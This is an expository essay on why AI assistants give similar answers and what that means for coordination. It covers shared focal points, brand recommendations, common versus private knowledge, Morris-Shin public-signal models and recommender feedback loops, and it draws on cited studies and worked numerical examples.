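In an informal test, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five models from five companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were told to match each other's answers on 75 short prompts. Their scores work out to an agreement rate of 43 percent. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and four answered Springfield when asked for a minor town in the United States.

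*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three possible reasons for the similarity between models. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the same names and associations are common in all of them. They then tune the models with human feedback, and if raters everywhere reward similar answers, the models may become more alike. Finally, most models have a similar internal design.

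Agreement alone doesn't show that any of these causes is present, since two models may both name Paris as the capital of France simply because it's the correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

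Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. But accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that pattern continues, users of competing assistants may get more similar answers as the assistants improve. However, the leaderboards included no human test-takers, and some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the way companies build models.

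*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an even stronger resemblance between forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This measure probably exaggerates the similarity. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts would tend to have correlated errors.

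Evidence about tuning is less direct. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and others, which found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code in its training data, and that models tuned on human feedback showed less variety than others. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also names tuning as the cause. It found that ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of two copies, the effective number of forecasters among *n* copies is

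*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives 1.4 for ten copies with a correlation of 0.68. The ten copies together were right on 67.6 percent of questions, no better than one copy alone, which was right on 70.2 percent. A user who asks the same assistant ten times is not getting ten opinions.

Tuning may also have the opposite effect. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) points out that raters tend to reward complete and balanced answers, which name several plausible options when a user asks for recommendations. Żatuchin did not test this separately, and how much each cause contributes remains uncertain.

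### Longer answers and the river of time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to many models, 50 times each, and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two responses with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

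Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a line of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. But any two responses to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. Their similarity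 was typically about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent of them mentioned a river. Among the 617 responses that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85.1 percent. By the formula above, there is about a 72 percent chance that two such responses would both mention a river.

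The weaver metaphor made up only 3.3 percent of the responses from Jiang and colleagues' models, far behind the dominant metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the many rare metaphors as evidence against a collapse into two ideas. But coordination is easiest when one answer is dominant and the alternatives are all rare, because two users are then more likely to get the same answer.

Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people given the same request would do so, so the models may simply have learned a focal point that humans already shared.

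### When models and people find different options obvious

A suggestion common among assistants can differ from what people would have chosen. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment shows this for the participants and models that had to match.

| Question | Most common answer among people | Most common answer among models |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose, 84% | Rose, 95% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% |
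| Car manufacturer | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% |
| Positive number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% |

Some of these differences have simple explanations. All the participants lived in the United States, where Ford and New York are natural choices. They took part in November, which made that month a focal point for them, just as 1990 was for the matchers in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment. The models' instructions did not specify a country or a date.

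Such differences matter when only some people use an assistant. Among the participants, 23 percent chose Toyota. A player who chose Toyota on a model's advice would therefore match 23 percent of the others, while Ford would match 47 percent. Now suppose a share *u* of all players followed the advice and the rest chose as before. Toyota would become the better answer once

*u* + 0.23(1 − *u*) > 0.47(1 − *u*),

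which happens when *u* exceeds about 19 percent. Below that level, advice from the assistant makes matching harder for those who follow it. Above it, the people who still rely on their own sense of the obvious answer are at a disadvantage.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the questions Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. These are the lists that included Mannheim and Calais. The models were again players, and the main comparison used seven of them, from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each question appeared 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

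The models agreed more often than people did when they could pick freely. When they had to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models often chose options that were central in some way, whereas the English participants also responded to other features, including cultural associations that the models missed.

More reasoning did not improve agreement. OpenAI's open-weight models can run at a low, medium or high level of reasoning, and the higher levels sometimes made agreement less common. The larger of the two models often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list. Picking the first option would be a reasonable rule if everyone saw the options in the same order, but the order varied.

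Rewording the prompt to ask for the option most culturally relevant to humans helped much more, raising the models' agreement to the human level or above on both sets of questions. Asking for the most salient option had almost no effect. The models seem to have contained the relevant information but not used it by default, much as the San Diego students could identify Shanghai as the odd one out but did not coordinate on it.

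### What users receive when they ask for recommendations

In most of these experiments, every copy of a model received the same prompt, but real users word the same request very differently. SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* reports an average similarity of only 0.081 among prompts that hundreds of people wrote for the same purpose.

Wording can change the suggestion. Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts that asked for startling imagery or for something other than the usual metaphor. Averaged over twelve topics, these prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 to about 35 percent. But they explicitly asked for originality, whereas people who want a good laptop may word their requests differently without wanting an unusual one.

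AI assistants rarely produce identical lists, even when given identical prompts. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. ChatGPT and Google's AI returned the same list of brands less than once in 100 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the same list in the same order appeared less than once in 1,000 times.

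Users can share a focal point even when their lists differ, because one name can appear in every list. Suppose an assistant always recommends brand X and adds four others, chosen at random from 20. Two users would get the same five brands only once in 4,845 times, but both would always see X. Fishkin and O'Donnell found that the share of answers in which a brand appeared was much steadier than its rank. According to *Study: AI Tools Give Wildly Inconsistent Brand Recommendations* (2026), a short summary of their work, differently worded prompts also returned a consistent core of brands.

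Żatuchin measured this core with newer models, putting 250 questions about business software, consulting, payments, online shopping and health technology to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. For 204 of the 250 questions in February, at least one brand appeared in 80 percent or more of the answers. All three systems named the same brand most often for 57 percent of the questions in February and 61 percent in September. The ranking of brands by overall share of recommendations also barely changed over the seven months.

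These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary users. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and 55 of the 250 named a brand in the study. They used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes answers more repetitive. Żatuchin also works at Rankfor.AI, a company that tracks brands in AI answers. A brand that appears in every answer isn't necessarily the one the assistant recommends most strongly.

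In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) came closer to what consumers see. They submitted 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, three times each. The recommended products often changed between repeats, although inconsistent product names may make the answers look less alike than they are.

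Two people who ask ChatGPT which headphones to buy may well see different selections, even if they use the same words. One reason may be that these systems search the web before answering, so the search results can vary as well as the model's random sampling. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5 percent of the websites they displayed as sources.

How an assistant presents its suggestions also affects whether they can become focal points. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 percent of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. When asked which phone had the best camera, ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max, while AI Overviews described the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as widely rated the best. A single pick gives users something to converge on only if it stays the same. Depending on the system, 27 to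 40 percent of the questions got answers that called a product the best on some repeats but not on others.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent each ChatGPT and Gemini question to the version offered to software developers, less than a third of a second after the public version answered. The two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12 percent of their source websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15 percent. Żatuchin used developer versions, and two of the three systems had no access to web search, so the high agreement in that study may not apply to the public versions.

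The audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues left out some differences between real users. Every request came from the Netherlands, and the ChatGPT and Gemini sessions had no account or conversation history. Users in several countries, with saved preferences and different languages, would probably get suggestions that match even less often. But people who need to coordinate often have a lot in common. Students in the same class live in the same town and may copy a question from the same assignment, so their suggestions may be more alike than those given to two randomly chosen users.

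## When people follow advice and expect others to follow it

Two students who need to meet might each ask an assistant where to go, and it might name the library both times. But if neither knows that the other asked, the matching answers give neither a reason to expect the other at the library. A student who thinks the other will go to their usual café should go there too, however good the assistant's advice generally is.

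### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

Geurts (2024) uses emails to illustrate the problem. Betty can email Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then send the same message to Barney, or she can send a single email to both. Fred and Barney learn the same fact either way, but only the joint email shows each of them that the other has learned it. Advice from an assistant is like the separate emails, while the sign in Schelling's department store is like the joint one.

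A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when every member knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who all arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each of them may still think that the others expect the class to start on time. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the encyclopedia, David Lewis published the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, in a book about conventions.

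A public signal is information that everyone receives, and that everyone knows everyone else receives. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies matter largely because they send public signals. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* applies the argument to a presidential inauguration. People who watch it know that everyone else is watching too, so they know that everyone else knows who the president is. This matters because, as Chwe points out, people are more willing to support an authority when others support it.

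Chwe explained some advertising in the same way. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) notes that advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is large, and are more likely to do so for goods that people use socially. A person choosing a messaging app wants to know which one other people will choose, and anyone who sees a Super Bowl commercial for an app at least knows that millions of others have just seen it too. An assistant may recommend an app to just as many people without any of them knowing that the others received the same recommendation.

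*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014) tested whether people treat these kinds of knowledge differently. Participants could take a risk by working with a partner, and the experimenters varied how the two learned the payoffs. In one version, a loudspeaker announced them, which gave the partners common knowledge. In another, a messenger informed both partners, which gave them only shared knowledge. In a third, each partner learned the payoffs privately. The four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

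The partner in the story was a butcher, and the unknown payoff was the day's price for hot dogs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10 percent of participants chose to work with the butcher when they had private knowledge of the price, just under half when they had shared knowledge, and about 90 percent when they had common knowledge.

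A user who doesn't know whether the others asked an assistant is most like the participants with private knowledge, while someone who knows that the whole class uses the same assistant is more like those with shared knowledge. The comparison is loose, since the participants learned about payoffs and nobody recommended an action to them. But it suggests that people could follow the same advice at very different rates depending on how visibly they receive it.

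### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which a few confirmations, unlike common knowledge, do nothing to help the players coordinate. Here is a version with two friends, Ana and Ben, who usually spend the evening at home. There is a concert on fewer than half of all evenings. If both go to it, each gains 2. Anyone who goes out alone loses 3, and anyone who stays home gets 0.

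Only Ana finds out whether there is a concert. If there is one, her computer automatically emails Ben's, his confirms that the email arrived, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Before deciding whether to go, Ana and Ben each see how many emails their own computer sent.

If Ben receives nothing, there is probably no concert, so he stays at home. Suppose Ana's computer sent one email and received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, with probability 1 percent, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99 percent. The first is slightly more likely, so the chance that Ben received nothing and is staying at home is a little above one-half. If Ana went, she would have a more than even chance of losing 3 and would otherwise gain at most 2, so she should stay at home.

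If Ben received Ana's first email but nothing after it, he can work out that his confirmation probably got lost, in which case Ana is staying at home and he should too. The same reasoning applies however many confirmations they exchange. The friends never go to the concert, even when both know about it and know that the other knows.

Real friends would probably not stay at home after ten confirmations. People seem to keep track of only a few layers of who knows what, and to treat an event they all witnessed together as known to everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense.

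The result also depends on the payoffs. If going alone cost only 1, Ana would need just a one-in-three chance that Ben was going. She could then go to every concert, and Ben could go whenever he received an email, and neither would gain by changing. In this game, unreliable private messages can be enough for coordination when the tipping threshold is somewhat below one-half, but not when it is above. By analogy, private advice might be enough to establish a better messaging app, but not to get two hunters to go after a stag, because the threshold there was two-thirds.

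Talking to a few other people doesn't necessarily help. Morris (2002) showed in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. Students who compare an assistant's answers with their friends may learn what those friends will do, but not the rest of the class.

### How much weight people give a shared answer

Many choices are a matter of degree. Suppose each seller of used bicycles wants to ask what their bicycle is worth, but also wants to stay close to what other sellers ask. Each seller has a public signal, the price an assistant gave everybody, and a private signal, the price their own experience suggests. Morris and Shin analysed this kind of problem. Let *r*, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the wish to match others. A seller's best price is then (1 − *r*) times their estimate of the bicycle's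 value plus *r* times the average price they expect others to ask.

The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a signal with large errors has low precision. Let *α* be the precision of the public signal and *β* that of each private signal. If *α* and *β* are equal, a seller who gets a figure of $100 from the assistant and $60 from their own experience has a best estimate of $80 for the value.

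But this seller should expect the other sellers' estimates to average $90, halfway between $100 and $80. The others also saw the assistant's price of $100, and their own experience should average out to the true value, which this seller puts at $80. By the same reasoning, this seller should expect the others to think that estimates average $95, halfway between $100 and $90. Each further round of guessing what others expect moves closer to the assistant's price, because it is the only number that all the sellers saw.

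In equilibrium, the weight that people put on the public signal is

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

To see why, let *w* be this weight and let both precisions be 1. A seller expects the average price to be *w* times the assistant's price plus (1 − *w*) times the true value. The seller wants to match this average, and so puts a weight of *rw* directly on the assistant's price and the remaining 1 − *rw* on their own estimate, half of which also comes from the assistant. So *w* = *rw* + (1 − *rw*)/2, which gives *w* = 1/(2 − *r*). The weight is 1/2 when *r* is 0, 2/3 when it is 0.5 and 5/6 when it is 0.8. In the last case the seller asks for about $93.

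These sellers all know that everybody saw the assistant's price. If only a share *u* of sellers saw it, and the users know this, the others rely on their own experience. The average price then responds less to the assistant, and the weight that users put on its price falls to

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *ru*)).

| Weight that users put on the assistant's price (*α* = *β* = 1) | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
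|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees it | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Half see it | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| One in ten see it | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Users' behaviour depends on the share of others they think consulted the assistant, which may be far from the true share. If every seller consulted it but each thought nobody else had, they would give its price a weight of 1/2 however much they wanted to match each other.

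An assistant gets extra influence from people's wish to match only if its answers also agree and its users know that they do. If it gave each seller a separate price with independent errors, those errors would cancel out in the average. Each seller would then treat the answer as private information and give it a weight of *α*/(*α* + *β*), whatever the value of *r*.

### When a shared answer does harm

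When the assistant's price is wrong, everyone receives the same error, and people who want to match each other give the price more weight than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin showed that people can end up further from the truth than if they had never seen the public signal. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and the assistant is only a quarter as precise as each person's own experience. The most accurate estimate would give the assistant's answer a weight of 0.2, but people who want to match each other give it 0.56. The average squared error is then 1.43, compared with 1 without the assistant. It would be 0.8 if people used the answer only to estimate the value.

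Svensson (2006) replied, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that this requires unusual conditions. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if *r* is above one-half and

*α*/*β* < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/8 when *r* is 3/4. The public signal is worse than no signal only if *α*/*β* is below 2*r* − 1, which is always less than 1. In this model, a public signal therefore does more good than harm if it is at least as precise as people's own information. With equal precisions and *r* at 0.8, the signal lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.72.

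Svensson was writing about central banks, which are usually better informed about the economy than any private person. Whether an AI assistant is better informed than its user likely depends on the question. It may be better informed than a first-time seller about bicycle prices, but less informed than a regular customer about how crowded a particular café gets on Fridays.

In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that when *r* is close to 1, the public signal has to be quite precise to be better than no public signal. At *r* = 0.95, for example, it must be at least 90 percent as precise as private information. They also considered errors that the public and private signals have in common, as when a mistaken belief is widespread. In their example, a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the common error, or a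 cruder figure that is free of it.

Suppose the common error is twice as large in the bank's source as in people's own information, and *r* is 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the cruder figure. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the common error is equally large in both. In that case the best estimate does better, with 0.20 against 0.35. The dispute matters for AI assistants because they learn from text that people write. A user may take an assistant's agreement as confirmation when both have picked up the same popular mistake.

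A signal that reaches only part of the public can be safer. In the example with the imprecise assistant, its users' average squared error is 1.43 when everyone sees the answer. If only half the people see it, and know this, users give it a weight of 0.29 and their error falls to 0.84, which is lower than with no assistant. Svensson cites work by Cornand and Heinemann, which found that more precise public information can help if it does not go to everyone.

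All of these calculations count only people's distance from the truth. In Morris and Shin's model, any gain one person makes by being closer to the others is someone else's loss. But in the messaging town, the whole benefit comes from matching, so an assistant that led everyone to the slightly worse app would still leave them better off than if they were split. Morris and colleagues note that economists who treated differences between people's actions as harmful in themselves reached different conclusions about public information.

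### Recommendations that contain no information

An assistant may also name an option for no good reason, as the models in *Can LLMs Coordinate?* did when they all answered 7. In the bicycle example, which has only one equilibrium, people would ignore an answer they knew to be arbitrary, because the formula gives no weight to a signal with zero precision. In a game with several equilibria, an arbitrary public signal can determine which one people choose, because each person who expects the others to respond to it should respond too.

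Economists call such a signal a sunspot. The name comes from William Jevons, who thought that sunspots affected the economy through agriculture. Morris and Shin point out that he therefore did not regard them as arbitrary. Later theorists, starting with Azariadis in 1981 and Cass and Shell in 1983, kept the name for signals that affect the economy only because people expect them to.

Kuang, Weber and Dana cite two experiments in which fewer than half of the players followed advice to choose a worse equilibrium. These experiments come close to testing an arbitrary signal, because the players learned nothing useful about the payoffs from the advice and could use it only to infer what the others might do. But if fewer than half of the players follow such advice, following it may not be worthwhile.

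Participants in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment usually followed the correlated-equilibrium recommendations, although each saw only their own, as in a private chat. But they knew the probabilities behind the recommendations, so they had some basis for predicting their partner's. Users of an AI assistant don't know the probabilities behind its advice, and can at most guess from their own answer what the assistant tells others.

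Psychologists have measured how people respond to advice from algorithms mostly in tasks where one person's result does not depend on anyone else's. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. People often discount an algorithm's advice compared with a human's, especially after seeing both make mistakes. When they have no information about performance, they often prefer the algorithm, and some recent experiments suggest that they rely on it too much. These findings do not directly show how often people would follow an assistant in a coordination game, because even someone who distrusts the assistant should follow it if enough others will.

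### Individual and shared advice in a market

Rebholz and colleagues tested what happens when people who affect one another's profits receive algorithmic advice. The 129 participants, all from the United Kingdom, played in fixed groups of three for 25 rounds. Each participant ran a firm and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 100 units. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, with a minimum of 0, and each unit cost 1 to make. After each round, participants saw what all three firms had produced.

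In the only equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 24.75 units and earns about 613. If all three cut their output to 16.5, the price nearly doubles and each earns about 817. But a firm that expects the other two to cut their output can earn more by producing 33, so an agreement to produce less is hard to maintain.

Some groups got no advice. The others got one of three kinds, produced by a simple formula rather than a language model. With individual advice, the formula recommended the output that would have earned each firm the most against its rivals' output in the previous round, plus a little random variation. With shared advice, all three firms saw the average of those recommendations. With collusive advice, each firm saw its individual recommendation minus 8.25 units, the difference between 24.75 and 16.5. The first recommendation was deliberately high, at around 55. Participants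 knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not whether it was biased.

The regression estimates in the study imply the following averages for the last round.

| Type of advice | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Shared | 27.5 | 448 |
| Individual | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual and collusive | 21.5 | 700 |

Firms without advice started near the equilibrium and then produced too much. Participants with advice started above the equilibrium, and all three kinds of advice helped them approach it. Over the rounds, participants with individual advice also moved closer to the recommendations, while those with shared advice did not. These two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they approached the equilibrium.

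Participants who knew that everyone saw the same number followed it less closely, whereas they should have followed it more closely if shared advice worked simply by giving people a focal point. However, this game gives participants a reason to deviate. Suppose the shared recommendation is 30 and a firm expects both rivals to follow it. The firm's best output is then (99 − 60)/2 = 19.5, well below the recommendation. The more a participant expects the others to follow a number that is too high, the further below it they should go. In a coordination game, the same expectation would be a reason to follow the recommendation. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that shared advice always attracts people, but it provides little evidence about how people choose between several equilibria.

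Rebholz and colleagues suggest other explanations too. The individual recommendations were better suited to each firm, and participants may have valued advice more because the instructions described it as individual, or because they felt it was their own. The last two explanations would also apply to the collusive advice, yet participants did not move closer to it over the rounds. It therefore seems more likely that participants followed the individual recommendations because they were better suited to each firm, although the experiment did not test any of these explanations. Participants' stated trust in the algorithm was moderate and did not differ significantly between the groups.

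Collusive advice left participants producing less at the end than any other group, even though every firm saw a different number. Their profits were significantly higher than with shared advice or no advice, but not significantly higher than with unbiased individual advice. Their output did not fall to 16.5 units, but it would have averaged about 20.6 even if everyone had followed the advice exactly, because the formula recommended producing more whenever rivals had produced less.

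Rebholz and colleagues lacked the money to test advice that was both shared and collusive. They think it highly plausible that such advice would also lower output, since shared recommendations helped sellers collude in a pricing experiment. Their results show that advice can move a whole group in one direction without giving everyone the same number. A bias that is the same for everyone is enough, even if each user believes the advice is personal.

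### What people expect of others who may use AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that others might. They recruited 241 people through the University of Bonn in April 2026 and had them play in groups of four. Each person had 20 hours to divide between a private project, which paid 1 coin per hour, and a joint one. The joint project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least.

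Any number of hours is an equilibrium if all four choose it. They earn 32 coins each if everyone contributes 20 hours, and 20 coins each if nobody contributes any. This is a stag hunt with four players, in which one cautious person is enough to prevent the best outcome.

Participants who knew that nobody in their group could use AI contributed 12.6 hours on average, compared with 10.4 for those who knew that some of the others might use it. The latter also expected less from the others (9.4 hours instead of 11.4) and felt less close to them. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that contributions would rise, because an assistant might help people see that everyone gains from full effort. When participants could base their contribution on the lowest one among the others, about 85 percent in both conditions gave more when the others did. The possibility of AI use therefore seems to have changed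 what people expected of each other more than how they responded to each other's contributions.

Their pessimism was reasonable, given what assistants recommend. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on this game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 81 answers and contributing all 20 hours in 11. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing all 20 hours in 95 answers.

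Suppose the other three members will each contribute either everything or nothing. Contributing everything is the better choice only if the chance that all three do so is above 20/32, or 62.5 percent. If all three ask Gemini separately and follow its advice, that chance is 0.95³, or 86 percent. If each is equally likely to ask either model, each has a 53 percent chance of being told "20 hours", and the chance that all three are told this is only 15 percent. In the second case, a user whose assistant recommends full effort does better to ignore that advice. Two assistants that each give consistent advice can therefore make it harder for their users to coordinate, particularly if nobody knows who asked which.

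Few experiments so far have given people AI advice before they play coordination games. Atella-Suri and Kube describe one by Jobu Babin and Chauhan (2026), who compared human and generative AI advice in coordination games and in games where players contribute to a common good. Both kinds of advice made participants more willing to act in the group's interest. The human advice appealed more to social norms and seemed more effective, while the AI advice focused on risk and strategy.

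Shen and colleagues (2025) gave one side in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma access to a chatbot. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, but the players without a chatbot saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) studied games in which an AI agent made the partner's decision. People trusted less and coordinated less well when they knew an agent was deciding, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI.

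In Bonn, uncertainty alone lowered contributions. One difference is that the Bonn participants had read an explicit message about possible AI use just before they chose. Another is that they needed all three other group members to contribute, so even a small doubt about each of them could matter. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest that a common AI recommendation or a prompt shared by the whole group might restore coordination. Researchers could test this by giving everyone in some groups the same advice and telling only some of those groups that all members had received it.

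## How repeated suggestions become habits and social norms

An assistant that people consult for years can influence its own later suggestions. If it recommends a restaurant, more people eat there and some of them write reviews. A later version may learn from those reviews, or find them in a web search, and recommend the restaurant again. Sales records and news articles can have the same effect.

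Whether such a loop makes a small lead grow depends on how strongly the assistant responds to popularity. Suppose that each year's new students choose between two equally good messaging apps. A share *φ* of them follow an assistant that has learned from the previous year's choices, and the others choose at random. If *x* was last year's share on A, and *g*(*x*) is the probability that the assistant now names A, this year's share is

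*φg*(*x*) + (1 − *φ*)/2.

If an assistant only reproduces last year's proportions, *g*(*x*) = *x*, and an accidental lead shrinks because some students choose at random. But an assistant may favour the most likely answer more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, *g*(*x*) = *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). If 55 percent of last year's students used A, the assistant now names A about 60 percent of the time.

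| Share of students on A | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% follow, assistant reproduces proportions | 55% | 54% | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| 30% follow, assistant exaggerates | 55% | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% follow, assistant exaggerates | 55% | 58% | 62% | 69% | 89% |

Squaring roughly doubles a small lead, and a share *φ* of the doubled lead carries over to the next year's students. The lead therefore grows if more than half of those students follow the assistant, even though students in the example don't care what the others use. If they also wanted to match each other, A could take over sooner.

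### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Online shops and streaming services ran loops like this long before people had AI assistants. Their recommender systems suggest products, films or songs to each user based on past choices, then learn from the choices that follow.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user picked one item based on their own preferences and the item's rank in a recommended list. In one set of simulations, the recommenders were trained once on early choices. In another, they were retrained after every step, so more and more of their data came from choices they had influenced.

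The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five in common, score 5/15. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the benchmark was a recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. Recommenders that learned once made users slightly too alike for a while. With repeated learning, every recommender except the one that made random suggestions pushed users' similarity further above the benchmark as the loop continued, without making users better off. Those who got the least out of their choices had generally become the most like their nearest neighbour.

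Users in Chaney and colleagues' study gained nothing from making the same choices as each other, so any similarity beyond what their tastes called for made them worse off. The same feedback loop could be useful in a coordination game, where players benefit from making the same choice.

Users may not notice that they are becoming more alike, because each of them can be discovering new things. Suppose three readers each buy two books in their own favourite genre, for a total of six titles. If a recommender then leads each of them to buy one book from their genre and the same two bestsellers, each reader buys three books instead of two. But the group buys five different titles instead of six, and the bestsellers make up six of the nine purchases. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that recommenders can increase the variety of each person's purchases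 while reducing the variety across the group.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1.1 million users and about 82,000 products. "Customers who bought this also bought" suggestions made total sales less diverse than no suggestions did, although individual shoppers' purchases sometimes became more varied. Shoppers explored new products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones. Niche products sold more copies than before but lost market share because sales of popular products grew more.

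Whether a recommender makes shoppers' purchases more alike depends on its design. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years. They retrained each recommender as new purchases came in and varied how often the simulated shoppers took its suggestions. One recommender, LightGCN, came to suggest only the 20 most popular items. When shoppers always followed it, the overlap between their purchases more than doubled. With NeuMF, the most accurate recommender they tested, the overlap fell by up to a third. Both recommenders made each shopper's purchases more varied.

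*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify that compared personalised podcast suggestions with lists of the podcasts most popular in each listener's demographic group. Personalisation made each listener's choices about 12 percent less diverse but the choices of all listeners together about 6 percent more diverse. This does not contradict the retail results, because the retailer's suggestions concentrated sales compared with no suggestions, whereas personalisation on Spotify spread listeners out compared with giving many of them the same popular list. An AI assistant that gives most users the same answer is more like the popular list than the personalised suggestions.

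### Eight histories of the same songs

In a recommender, the loop runs through a company's data, but it can also run through what people see each other do. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, now known as Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

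The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds". Each world started with zero downloads, and its members saw only the counts from their own world. This let the researchers compare how the same songs fared in each world. They measured each song's quality by its downloads among participants who saw no counts.

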